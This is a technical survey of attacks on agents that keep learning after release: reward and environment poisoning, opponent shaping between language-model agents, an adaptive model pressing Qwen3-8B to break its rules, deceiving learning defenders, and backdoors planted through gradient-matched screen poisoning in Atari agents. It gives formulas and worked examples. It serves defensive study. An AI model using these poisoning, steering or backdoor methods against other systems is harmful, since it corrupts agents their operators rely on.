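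If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can hold each action for more than m rounds, which gives the opponent time to react, and then judge the action by its average result. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows in proportion to T^(2/3), while ordinary regret can grow as slowly as √T. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds. De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm works similarly, following each strategy for longer and longer stretches. This makes the agent less secure, because it is a victim with a frozen policy during each stretch.

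*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extended the analysis to games with changing states. It achieved policy regret of order √T when the adversary has a limited memory, always responds to the same recent policies in the same way, and responds similarly to similar policies. An attacker that is still training violates the second condition, because its response to the same victim changes as it improves.

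A learner has better prospects when its opponents pursue their own interests. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues showed that the two kinds of regret can conflict, so that a learner cannot keep both small, but that the conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms, such as EXP3, whose choices depend only slightly on the last few moves. A stranger who wants rating points may behave roughly like this, but someone trying to ruin the agent has no reason to.

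### Choosing among policies prepared in advance

Some recent systems adapt during use without changing the agent's network. Liu, Deng and colleagues developed one called PROTECTED for simulated robots whose sensor readings an attacker can distort. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee low regret compared with every possible policy from a practical amount of experience. They therefore train a small set of policies before release and let the agent choose among them during use.

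Training adds one policy at a time, each chosen to do better against some attacker than any mixture of the existing ones. After release, EXP3 picks one policy at the start of each episode and updates the policies' weights using the episode's total reward, which the attacker can't alter. The average regret compared with all possible policies is at most the EXP3 bound plus how much better a policy outside the trained set could have done.

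The table compares PROTECTED, using five policies, with the best of three frozen defences on each task. Each score is the average reward over 50 episodes under the strongest attack the researchers used.

| Robot | Best frozen defence, no attack | PROTECTED, no attack | Best frozen defence, attacked | PROTECTED, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
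| Halfcheetah | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED's gains under attack are large on Walker2d and Ant, but on Hopper and Halfcheetah they are smaller than the standard deviation of its scores. Some of the improvement must come from better policies rather than adaptation, since PROTECTED scored about 50% higher on Walker2d even without an attack.

PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as earlier methods, and then up to 800 episodes to adapt to an attacker that did not change. When an attacker of the Ant robot switched on and off, PROTECTED still earned a higher average reward than the frozen defences. Liu, Deng and colleagues found that three policies were enough to beat the frozen defences, although they proved that some problems need a number of policies that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

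An attacker who knows the agent's set of policies has a harder task than one who faces a single policy, because the agent will move towards whichever policy best resists the attack. The attacker must therefore find an attack that hurts even that policy.

Other researchers have used the same idea but choose between policies differently. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained several policies for steering a drone around moving obstacles, each against a different strength of interference. The drone tracks how well each policy has worked, giving less weight to older results so it can adapt when an attacker changes methods. In simulations with falsified sensor data, it took shorter paths and avoided conflicts more often than drones with a single robust policy. In *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered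 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2026), a language model combines pre-trained defence agents as a simulated intruder moves from scouting a network to breaking in and causing damage. This system earned higher rewards than the alternatives after each change of phase.

### Changing the weights during use

An agent that chooses among fixed policies can only give replies that at least one of them already contains. If all five policies on the game server misjudged rings of stones, the agent would lose whichever one it chose. To learn a new reply, it would have to change the network's weights.

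*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small language model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to follow several complex rules while another model, which adapted as the first improved, tried to persuade it to break them. A separate program checked each reply against the rules and supplied the reward, so the attacker played no part in scoring. The system trained a small set of added weights on these conversations while the model remained in use.

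Before any learning, the attacker cut the model's rate of following the rules from 54.3% to 27.2%. After 100 scenarios, the best training method had raised the rate to 75.2%, and two other methods reached 49.0% and 43.9%. Showing the model examples from earlier scenarios, without changing its weights, resulted in a rate of 24.1%. The best method also helped on scenarios the model had not yet trained on, where the average success rate was 61.2%.

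With one of the weaker methods, performance improved as the system kept records of past experience for up to 25 updates, but training collapsed when it kept them for 50. By then the model had changed so much that the old records no longer described its behaviour. Fallah and colleagues also measured forgetting, which was 4.2 percentage points for the best method. That figure covers only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse at ordinary work. The researchers had set up the attacker to win each conversation, without regard to what the defender learned from it.

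Developers can teach an agent new responses with less exposure to real attackers by retraining it in simulation. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) deals with network intruders who gain new kinds of action. The system first learns how a simulated attacker could use those actions, then adapts the defender. This is closer to offline adversarial training, because the defender learns from attackers the developers control. It requires the developers to know what the new actions are.

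An operator who lets an agent learn after release can keep some of the assurance that a frozen agent gives, but how much depends on the method. With PROTECTED, learning adjusts five numbers, and the developers can test all five policies before release. An attacker who managed to falsify the rewards could make the agent use the worst of these policies for the situation, but not one that the developers had never seen. When learning changes the agent's weights, every update produces a policy that the developers have not tested.

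## How can an adversary shape what an agent learns just by how it behaves?

An adversary's moves help determine which situations a learning agent meets and which of its actions are rewarded. An adversary can therefore teach the agent bad habits without breaking any rules or falsifying any data. Researchers have done this in small games, in simple control tasks and with a language model. They have also found that some habits are impossible to teach this way and that some learning algorithms are much harder to steer than others.

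### Making a bad habit pay

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a victim and one other player, its peer. The peer can play a or b. The victim can play a, play b or do nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, r for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch. By default, the peer always plays a, so the victim learns to play a and earns 1 every round.

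Now suppose an attacker controls the peer and wants the victim to do nothing. If the peer plays a with probability p, the victim earns on average p from playing a, 1 − p from playing b and r from doing nothing. Either p or 1 − p is at least 0.5, so the attack can work only if r is above 0.5. If r = 0.6 and the peer plays a and b with equal probability, the victim averages 0.5 from playing either one and 0.6 from doing nothing. The victim learns to do nothing, and its payoff falls from 1 to 0.6.

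Every reward in the victim's experience is genuine, so an operator who checked the records for tampering would find none. The victim has correctly learned the best reply to this peer. The damage can outlast the attack, because a victim that has learned to do nothing will keep earning 0.6 after the peer returns to normal, until it tries action a again. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker who can rewrite rewards. Such an attacker could simply raise r above 1, whatever its original value.

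On a public server, the attacker is only one of many opponents. Suppose the victim can't tell them apart, and the attacker always plays b while everyone else always plays a. With r = 0.6, doing nothing becomes the victim's best choice once the attacker's share of the rounds passes 40%. With r = 0.9, a share of just over 10% is enough, but by doing nothing the victim then loses only 0.1 a round against ordinary opponents, instead of 0.4. In this game, an attacker needs a larger share of the rounds to teach a more harmful habit.

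### Which habits can an attacker teach?

The paper expresses the attacker's general problem as an optimisation:

minimise Cost(π₁, π₁⁰) subject to Opt_ε(π₁) ⊆ Π†(π₁)

Here π₁⁰ is the peer's normal policy and π₁ is the policy the attacker gives it. Opt_ε(π₁) is the set of policies that earn the victim a return within ε of the best possible against π₁. Π†(π₁) is the set of policies that agree with the target policy in every situation that comes up. The condition therefore requires that any policy a reasonably good learner might settle on follows the target policy in those situations.

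The cost measures how far the peer departs from its normal behaviour, since a larger departure is easier to notice. Its simplest form adds up the sizes of the changes in the peer's action probabilities over all situations. An even mix in the matching game has a cost of 1, because the probability of a falls by 0.5 and the probability of b rises by 0.5. With r = 0.6, the attacker can reduce the cost to just over 0.8 by playing a just under 60% of the time.

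The matching game with r below 0.5 shows that some target policies are impossible to force. The researchers prove that deciding whether an attacker can force a given target is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can settle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is hard because the peer's behaviour affects both the rewards in each situation and how often each situation arises. The researchers can solve it efficiently when the peer's moves don't affect which situation comes next. Worst-case hardness gives a defender little protection, because an attacker may settle for any harmful target that happens to be easy.

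For the general case, the researchers wrote an algorithm that changes the peer's policy a little at a time and recalculates how often each situation arises after every change. They tested it on two small problems:

- In a navigation task with nine locations, the victim gains 5 points when it moves in the same direction as its peer and loses 5 when it doesn't. The peer normally always goes left, and the attacker wants the victim to go right everywhere.
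- In a warehouse, the victim orders stock and the attacker creates the demand for it. The attacker wants the victim to top up its stock to seven items every time.

The algorithm found attacks that took less effort than simpler methods, such as having the peer always go right. Attacks took more effort when the attacker controlled only part of the peer's behaviour, and sometimes the algorithm found none. The same happened when the victim learned less accurately, because the attacker then had to make the target policy better than the alternatives by a wider margin.

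The researchers also attacked neural-network agents whose reward increases as they get closer to a goal. The attacker tried to teach them a target policy of stopping a short distance away. When the agents moved along a line, the attacker could stand in the way. On a flat surface it couldn't easily block the victim, so the researchers penalized the victim for coming near the attacker. After training each attacker, they trained five new victims beside it. These victims generally ended up closer to the target policy than victims trained beside a random or hand-written opponent. However, the attacker was each victim's only peer, so it had much more influence than a stranger would have on a busy server.

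### Messages that have no effect on the task

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker with even less power. The attacker can only add a message to what the victim observes, without hiding anything or changing the rewards or what happens next. While the victim trains, each situation s always comes with the same message f(s). Real equivalents might be tags on items in a recommender system, pictures on a roadside billboard, or market orders too far from the current price for anyone to accept.

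Lu and colleagues prove that such messages cannot influence a *tabular* learner, which keeps a separate table entry for each combination of situation and message. Because the rule is fixed, the victim only sees situation s with the message f(s), so it uses one entry per situation. A different rule would change which entries it uses, but not the rewards that go into them. The proof assumes that all the entries for a situation start equal.

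A neural network doesn't store what it learns about each situation separately, so learning about one situation also changes its behaviour in others. The attacker's messages are part of the network's input, and the attacker can choose them so that these side effects do harm. In a task where the victim balances a pole on a cart, Lu and colleagues compared the weight changes from the early and late parts of each attempt. Under the attacker's messages, the two sets of changes opposed each other, so learning about one part undid learning about the other. When the researchers trained the messages to help instead, the changes reinforced each other and the victim learned faster.

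In all four tasks (the pole, a pendulum, a robot arm and a simplified version of Breakout), victims that received the harmful messages did much worse during training than those that received random or blank ones. The attacker could also use messages to control the victim after training. In the robot-arm task, it sent messages during training that made the victim's movements depend on them. It then sent new messages that guided the arm to a point it chose instead of the victim's own goal. It did this almost as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly, although it had never practised on that victim.

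To develop the attack on the pole task, the researchers trained more than eight million victims from scratch. This took only two hours on four graphics processors because the task is so simple, but doing the same with a large agent would take far more computation. The attacker also needs a close copy of the victim's training process to practise on.

The practice mattered because it let the attacker plan for the victim's whole course of learning. Lu and colleagues compared this attacker with one that learned alongside a single victim. The second attacker had more freedom, since it could change its messages during training and choose them at random. It did less damage because it didn't account for how the victim would change over time, and the victim eventually learned to ignore the messages.

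Lu and colleagues suggest removing any input that outsiders can control and the task doesn't need. For example, a trading agent might ignore orders far from the current price. But the agent on the game server can't ignore its opponent's moves, so this defence wouldn't block the main route for an attack.

### Opponent shaping

An attacker that can predict how a victim learns can treat it as part of the environment, even while the victim is still learning. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) shows how to do this in repeated games. The attacker knows the payoffs, the victim's starting estimates and its update rule, and sees every move, so it can calculate the victim's current value estimates exactly by repeating the victim's updates.

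These estimates determine the probability of each of the victim's next moves, and the attacker's moves affect how the estimates change. The attacker can therefore treat the estimates as part of the state, which makes its task an ordinary reinforcement learning problem again. It can then give up reward now to shift the victim's estimates toward values that will earn it more reward later. If the attacker can predict how the victim learns, it regains much of the advantage it had over a frozen agent.

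*Opponent shaping* means learning to steer another player's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes how the methods developed. An early one, LOLA, builds the opponent's update rule into the agent's own updates. It requires knowledge of that rule and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent. Later methods, such as M-FOS, treat a long series of the opponent's updates as a single game and learn by trial and error which behaviour works best over the whole series.

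Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the later approach to language models. They had two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, play repeated two-choice games. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the *naive learner*, updated its weights after every episode to increase its reward, as if its opponent were a fixed part of the environment. The other copy, the *shaper*, updated only after all five episodes, to increase its total reward for the trial. The shaper also received a running count of the outcomes, which helped it track how its opponent was changing, but it had no access to the naive learner's weights.

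Their version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the tit-for-tat example, except that a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. Two naive learners ended up always defecting, and each earned 1 point a round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and the naive learner earned 0.10. The naive learner had learned to cooperate almost all the time with a player that almost always defected, although it could have earned at least 1 point a round by defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply and held its cooperation at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating. Finally, it slowly withdrew most of the cooperation that remained.

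The table gives average points per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner against the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses a point if they differ. In chicken, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 points and the second gets 1, but if both go straight, each loses 5. In stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, though hunting a hare alone is safer. The shaper helped its opponent in stag hunt because the two players' interests coincided.

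The shaper's extra information doesn't explain these results. When the researchers gave a naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode, it did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that began with different tendencies, earning between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The matching pennies result is striking because the naive learner could have held its average loss to zero by choosing at random. With the usual settings, naive learners in this game fell into predictable play even against each other, so the researchers lowered the naive learners' learning rate. The shaper still beat them almost every round. The experiment covers only one small model and games with two choices, and the naive learners trained only on games against the shaper. On a public server, a shaper would supply a much smaller share of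 the agent's experience.

### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

A no-regret learner would not have made the same mistake in the prisoner's dilemma. Against any move, defecting scores one point more than cooperating, so a learner that keeps cooperating builds up about one point of regret a round. But in some other games, an adversary can still steer a learner that is guaranteed to have low regret.

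A game's *Stackelberg value* is the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player choose its best reply. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, an attacker can earn almost this much per round against any no-regret learner by repeating a suitable strategy until the learner finds the best reply. Against some no-regret learners, the attacker can earn more than the Stackelberg value.

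Many standard algorithms, including common versions of EXP3, are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely play an action whose total reward so far is far below another's. The following game slightly simplifies an example from Deng and colleagues. The attacker chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and each cell gives the attacker's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
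| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker wants the outcome Bottom and Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the attacker loses 2. The most it can get by committing to a strategy is 0.

Suppose instead that the attacker plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. After the first 500 rounds, the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so the learner has been playing Left. When the attacker switches to Bottom, Left loses a point every round and drops behind Right after about 50 rounds. Middle gains a point every round, but because it starts at −500, it catches up with Right only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for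 about 450 rounds, and the attacker earns about 900 points.

The learner ends with a total of about zero. Playing Left in every round would have earned it −450, and playing Middle or Right in every round would have earned it 0, so its regret is also about zero. But it would have gained 450 points by playing Middle in the rounds when it played Right. The attacker spent the first half of the game making Middle look bad, then profited in the second half because the learner was still counting those early rounds.

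*Swap regret* detects this kind of mistake. For each action, it compares the reward the learner got in the rounds when it played that action with what another action would have earned in those rounds. The learner in the example has a swap regret of about 450. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, an attacker can beat the Stackelberg value by at most a shrinking margin per round. A standard method converts a no-regret algorithm into one with this stronger property. Any no-regret learner has the same protection in zero-sum games and in games where it has only two actions.

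Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that finding a nearly optimal steering plan against a broad class of mean-based learners is NP-hard in games that aren't zero-sum, even for an attacker who knows the learning rule. This doesn't rule out simple plans that work well in particular games, such as playing Top and then Bottom.

In zero-sum games, the attacker's task is easy, but it gains little. If it chooses the best reply to the learner's current policy in every round, its payoff is within the learner's regret bound of what the best possible plan would achieve. An attacker can gain more by exploiting the learner's delayed reactions, but against a no-regret learner this extra gain per round also shrinks to zero.

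This is reassuring for the agent on the game server only if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be a true no-regret learner, which isn't guaranteed for neural-network agents in games like Go. Second, the attacker must care only about the result of each game. A stranger who loses on purpose to teach the agent a bad habit has other aims, so the contest isn't zero-sum.

The stranger knows the rules and what counts as a win, but *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) points out that players in many real settings know only their own payoffs, which makes steering harder to plan.

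### Attackers who hide what they want

An agent that learns from attacks may also try to learn what its attackers want, and they can mislead it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 point and the attacker gains 3 points at A or 1 at B. If it fails, both sides score 0. The attacker knows how often the guard protects each target, but not where the guard is at any given moment.

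If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three-quarters of the time. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker. Under the usual assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, it chooses A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average.

Now suppose the attacker acts as if A were worth only 1 point. The defender learns to split the guard's time equally. The attacker then attacks A and earns 1.5, while the defender's average loss doubles to 0.5. Because the attacker behaves consistently, the defender can't distinguish it from one that really values the targets equally.

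Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in this kind of game can always do its best by leading the defender to a *maximin* strategy, the one that gives the defender the best result against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have computed this strategy without observing any attacks, so it gains nothing by learning. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis beyond security games and shows that the deceiver can always compute optimal or near-optimal false preferences.

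A defender who expects deception can reduce what the attacker gains from it. In the guard example, the defender could protect B 49% of the time instead of 50% whenever it learns that an equal split is best. An attacker who pretends to value the targets equally would then have to attack B to keep up the pretence, and would get only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it gets by being honest. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for choosing such responses in advance. In randomly generated games, defenders who used it did significantly better than those who ignored the deception.

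Their model leaves out what the attacker gives up while the defender is still learning. On the game server, a stranger who conceals a winning trick loses the games the trick would have won. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes earlier work that exploits this kind of loss. A defender that is more patient than the attacker can learn in a way that makes responding honestly the attacker's better choice.

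## How does poisoned experience become a bad policy?

Poisoned experience makes an agent misjudge how good its actions are. If the mistake is large enough, the agent changes what it does and may then stop collecting the experience that would have corrected the mistake. The agent may end up playing badly in general, following a policy the attacker chose, forgetting how to play normally, or playing well except in a few situations.

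### How 41 bad rounds change a policy

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 against honest opponents, and action B always gives 0.6. The agent averages the rewards it has received from each action and picks the action with the higher average. After 60 rounds of A against honest opponents, A's average is 1.

An adversary now reduces A's reward to 0, either by falsifying the score or through its own play. After 40 rounds of this, A's average is 60/100, or 0.6. After one more, it is 60/101, or 0.594, and the agent switches to B.

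After the adversary leaves, an agent that no longer explores receives no more rewards from A, so A's average stays at 0.594. The agent then loses 0.4 in every honest round. After 1,000 such rounds, it has lost 400 points, about ten times the 41 it lost during the attack.

If the agent instead tries A in 5% of rounds, it recovers. Two unpoisoned tries raise A's average to 62/103, or 0.602, and the agent returns to A. This takes about 40 rounds on average. But once the agent is back on A, trying B in 5% of rounds lowers its average reward by 0.02 points a round.

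How easily an adversary can poison the agent also depends on how the agent averages its rewards. With a plain average, a long honest history protects it. After 600 honest rounds, the adversary would need 401 hostile ones to bring A's estimate below 0.6. Many agents instead give more weight to recent experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, each hostile round cuts A's estimate by a tenth, so five rounds take it from 1 to 0.59. A single honest try then brings it back to 0.63. This weighting helps an agent adapt quickly to new attacks, and recover quickly if it keeps exploring, but it also lets an adversary poison it in fewer rounds.

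### How the error spreads to earlier situations

Most tasks involve a series of choices, and an error about a late choice affects the estimates for earlier ones. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, write the poisoned Q-learning update by adding a false amount δ to the reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

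The false amount immediately changes Q(s, a) by ηδ. When the agent next reaches s from an earlier state, it uses the highest estimate at s to update its estimate for that earlier state. If the altered estimate is the highest, part of the error moves back a step, shrinking by the discount factor γ each time it does.

If the attacker alters every reward by up to Δ, the errors in an estimate can add up to Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually stay within this distance of the correct values, and that an attacker can cause an error that large. With γ = 0.9, an estimate can be wrong by ten times the largest change to any single reward.

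To change the agent's choice, the attacker has to close the gap between the best action and the next best. It can push one estimate down and the other up, so the agent is safe in the long run if every such gap exceeds 2Δ/(1 − γ). This guarantee is of little use on the game server, where turning a win into a loss changes the reward by 2, the largest change possible.

The spread of errors can also reduce the number of hostile rounds an attack needs. Suppose the agent must first decide whether to enter the position where it can play A or B. Entering gives no immediate reward, and another route is worth 0.7. With γ = 0.9, entering is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent enters. After 18 hostile rounds, A's average is 60/78, or 0.77. The agent now values entering at only 0.69 and takes the other route. It still rates A above B, but it no longer reaches the position where it could play A. The earlier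 choice changes after 18 hostile rounds, compared with 41 for the choice between A and B, because it had a smaller margin.

Errors that make an action look too bad spread less than errors that make it look too good. Entering can't seem worth less than 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, however low A's estimate falls, because B is still available. An inflated estimate for A isn't limited in this way, because the update always uses the highest estimate.

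Some agents learn a model of how the environment works and use it to plan. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies an attacker who slips false transitions into the new data such an agent uses to update its model. The agent may then plan well for an environment that differs from the real one.

### Why poisoning a fixed dataset is different

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset can see all the data before learning starts. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two states and two actions, stay and move. The dataset has four records, one for each action in each state. Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying forever gives a total discounted reward of 10, while moving once and then staying gives 9, so the agent learns to stay.

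The attacker wants the agent to keep moving, so it swaps the rewards in all four records, and the agent learns to move every time. Because the attacker has the whole dataset, it can calculate the smallest change that achieves this with a chosen safety margin. In a larger test, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 records. The attacker redirected it to a different destination by changing the rewards by less than 1% of their overall size.

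When data arrive in a stream, their order matters. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies attacks on classifiers that update after every example. A change to one example affects every later version of the classifier. If the learning rate falls quickly, the first few examples have the most influence, and the attacks concentrated on those. However, the attacker knew the whole stream in advance, and what the classifier learned did not affect which examples arrived next.

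A reinforcement learning agent helps create its own stream of training data. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can only change the current round of experience, because later experience doesn't exist yet. An attacker who considers only immediate rewards may even help the victim. In their example, the attacker gets the agent to take an action that gives a smaller reward at first but leads to a much higher one several steps later.

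An attacker can be effective without knowing what data will come next. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats poisoning as a control problem in which the attacker repeatedly chooses the best change given the learner's current state. These attacks were close to optimal even though the attacker knew neither the future examples nor their distribution. That study didn't cover reinforcement learning, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that attackers gain a large advantage by watching a Q-learning agent's estimates. Such an attacker can guide the agent to a rarely visited situation and then change its behaviour there. An attacker that follows a fixed rule has to wait for the agent to get there by random exploration, which can take exponentially longer as the number of situations grows.

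An early error also helps the attacker by changing which data the agent collects, which can't happen with a fixed dataset. Suppose the adversary is the opponent in the agent's first round of A. A's average is then 0 after one record, and an agent that doesn't explore never tries A again. If the operator later finds and deletes that record, the agent has no honest records of A, whereas a fixed dataset would still contain them.

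### A general loss of performance

An attacker may want the agent to earn as little reward as possible. If poisoned updates make good actions less likely, the agent reaches fewer situations where it could earn a lot. It then has less experience of those situations to learn from, so a temporary loss of skill can slow its later learning.

An attacker who can poison only some updates has to choose which ones. Sun and colleagues built an attack that estimates how easily each update could change the victim's policy and poisons only the most vulnerable ones. To predict the effect of a change, the attacker imitates the victim's learning on the same experience. The attacker also has to intercept and alter that experience, which a stranger on the game server can't do.

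This kind of damage is relatively easy to notice because the agent's scores fall. The drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause, since scores may also fall when the agent meets stronger opponents.

### A policy the attacker has chosen

An attacker can teach a target policy by making the agent learn from an altered environment in which that policy is the best. Rakhsha and colleagues do this by lowering the rewards of all the actions that compete with the target policy, while leaving the target policy's own rewards unchanged.

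They first show that the attacker need not compare the target policy with every alternative. It only has to beat the policies that differ from it in a single situation. With 100 situations and two actions, that means 100 comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1. The attacker then lowers the reward for each competing action a in situation s by

max{0, (ρ′ − ρ† + ε) / μ′(s)}

Here ρ† is the average reward per step of the target policy. ρ′ is the same average for a policy that follows the target except that it takes action a in situation s, and μ′(s) is the share of time this second policy spends in s. The margin ε makes the target policy clearly better than the alternatives.

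In the two-action example, an attacker who wants the agent to play B with a margin of 0.1 lowers A's reward by 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. A's reward then appears to be 0.5, while B's is still 0.6. The attacker has to alter the reward each time the agent explores A, but does nothing while the agent plays B.

The attacker therefore needs to tamper less as the attack succeeds. A learner with low regret soon settles on whatever policy seems best, so the number of times it departs from the target policy is roughly proportional to its regret divided by ε. Ignoring constants, a learner whose regret grows as √T over T steps departs from the target in about 10,000 of its first million steps if ε = 0.1. A better learning algorithm helps the attacker because it finds the best policy in the altered environment sooner.

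Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on a simulated learner in an environment with four states. When the attacker altered only the competing actions, the learner adopted the target policy and the average size of the attacker's changes per step shrank towards zero. When the attacker also altered the target policy's rewards, it had to keep making changes for as long as the learner followed that policy.

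An attacker can also leave the rewards alone and change which situation follows an action. In one version, the attacker makes actions outside the target policy more likely to lead to the situation with the worst prospects. A rough equivalent on the game server would be an opponent who plays well only when the agent departs from the target policy. The attack fails if, for example, every situation offers the same rewards, because where the agent ends up then makes no difference.

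These attacks require detailed knowledge of the environment. Later work relaxed or extended the assumptions:

- Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, extended the method to Q-learning and found that altering rewards and transitions together can cost the attacker less.
- *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm, but faces a series of learners one after another.

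Some environments resist this kind of steering. The attacker described above can change the reward of each action in each situation separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies environments where rewards depend on shared features, so changing one action's reward can also change others. It gives an exact test of whether an attacker can make the target policy the best one without changing the rewards that policy earns. If the attacker can't, the total tampering needed for a successful attack on at least one standard learner keeps growing in proportion to time.

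The researchers applied the test to simplified versions of three simulated control tasks. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the victim learned the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases, and when it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. The same task could pass or fail, depending on which features the learning program had found. The result therefore applies to the simplified version and doesn't guarantee that the original task is safe.

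### Forgetting how to play normally

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier skills when a system learns something new. Neural networks are prone to it because they use the same weights in different situations. *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games* (2020) describes how a game-playing agent that adapts to its recent opponents may no longer respond properly to earlier ones. The humanoid runner that trained only against an adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker this way.

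Poisoned experience can produce a bad policy even if every record is accurate. An attacker who fills the agent's experience with strange games harms it mainly by crowding out normal ones. A replay memory only delays the harm until new games replace the older ones.

An attacker can also cause forgetting more directly. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) made learners forget earlier tasks by adding carefully chosen noise to the data for the newest one. The attacker needed the learner's current weights but none of the data from earlier tasks. *PACOL* (2023) describes an attack that makes a learner forget one chosen task while its performance on others may seem unaffected, so an operator who tests only a few skills could miss it. Both studies concern learners that face a sequence of tasks, rather than agents that play games.

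Reinforcement learning may be less prone to forgetting than some other methods. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that language models forgot less when they learned from their own outputs, because this changed their behaviour less. The further a model's outputs on the new task moved from the original model's, the more it forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on a model's own recent outputs. The agent on the game server is partly protected because it learns from its own moves. But its opponents influence which positions it sees, so they can shift its training away from normal play.

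### A fault that appears only in chosen situations

An attacker may want the agent to play normally until a particular situation arises, and then misbehave. In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) planted this kind of fault in agents learning the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. The attacker could slightly alter some of the training screens, but not the agents' actions or rewards.

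The method uses *gradients*, which show how to change a network's weights to achieve a goal. The attacker first calculates the gradient that would make the agent take a chosen wrong action on a target screen. It then adjusts the pixels of ordinary training screens until learning from them pushes the weights in a similar direction. In symbols, it minimises

1 − (g_train · g_attack) / (|g_train| |g_attack|)

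where g_train is the gradient from the training data and g_attack is the one the attacker wants. The expression is zero when the two point the same way. The agent then acquires the fault while it is learning to play, even if the target screen never appears in training.

In Breakout, the attacker could induce any of the four possible actions without lowering the agents' scores, while changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack was harder in Seaquest. Unpoisoned agents usually responded to the target screen by moving up and right while firing, and they scored 1,696 on average. The table shows the results when the attacker altered 25% of the training screens.

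| Action the attacker wanted | Chosen on target screen, changes up to 1 | Average score | Chosen on target screen, changes up to 8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 1,126 | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 951 | 66% | 858 |
| Up and right | 76% | 1,979 | 88% | 2,139 |
| Down and left | 79% | 927 | 85% | 842 |

The stronger attack roughly halved the score, except when the wrong action closely resembled the usual one. An operator might therefore notice the lower score without finding the fault.

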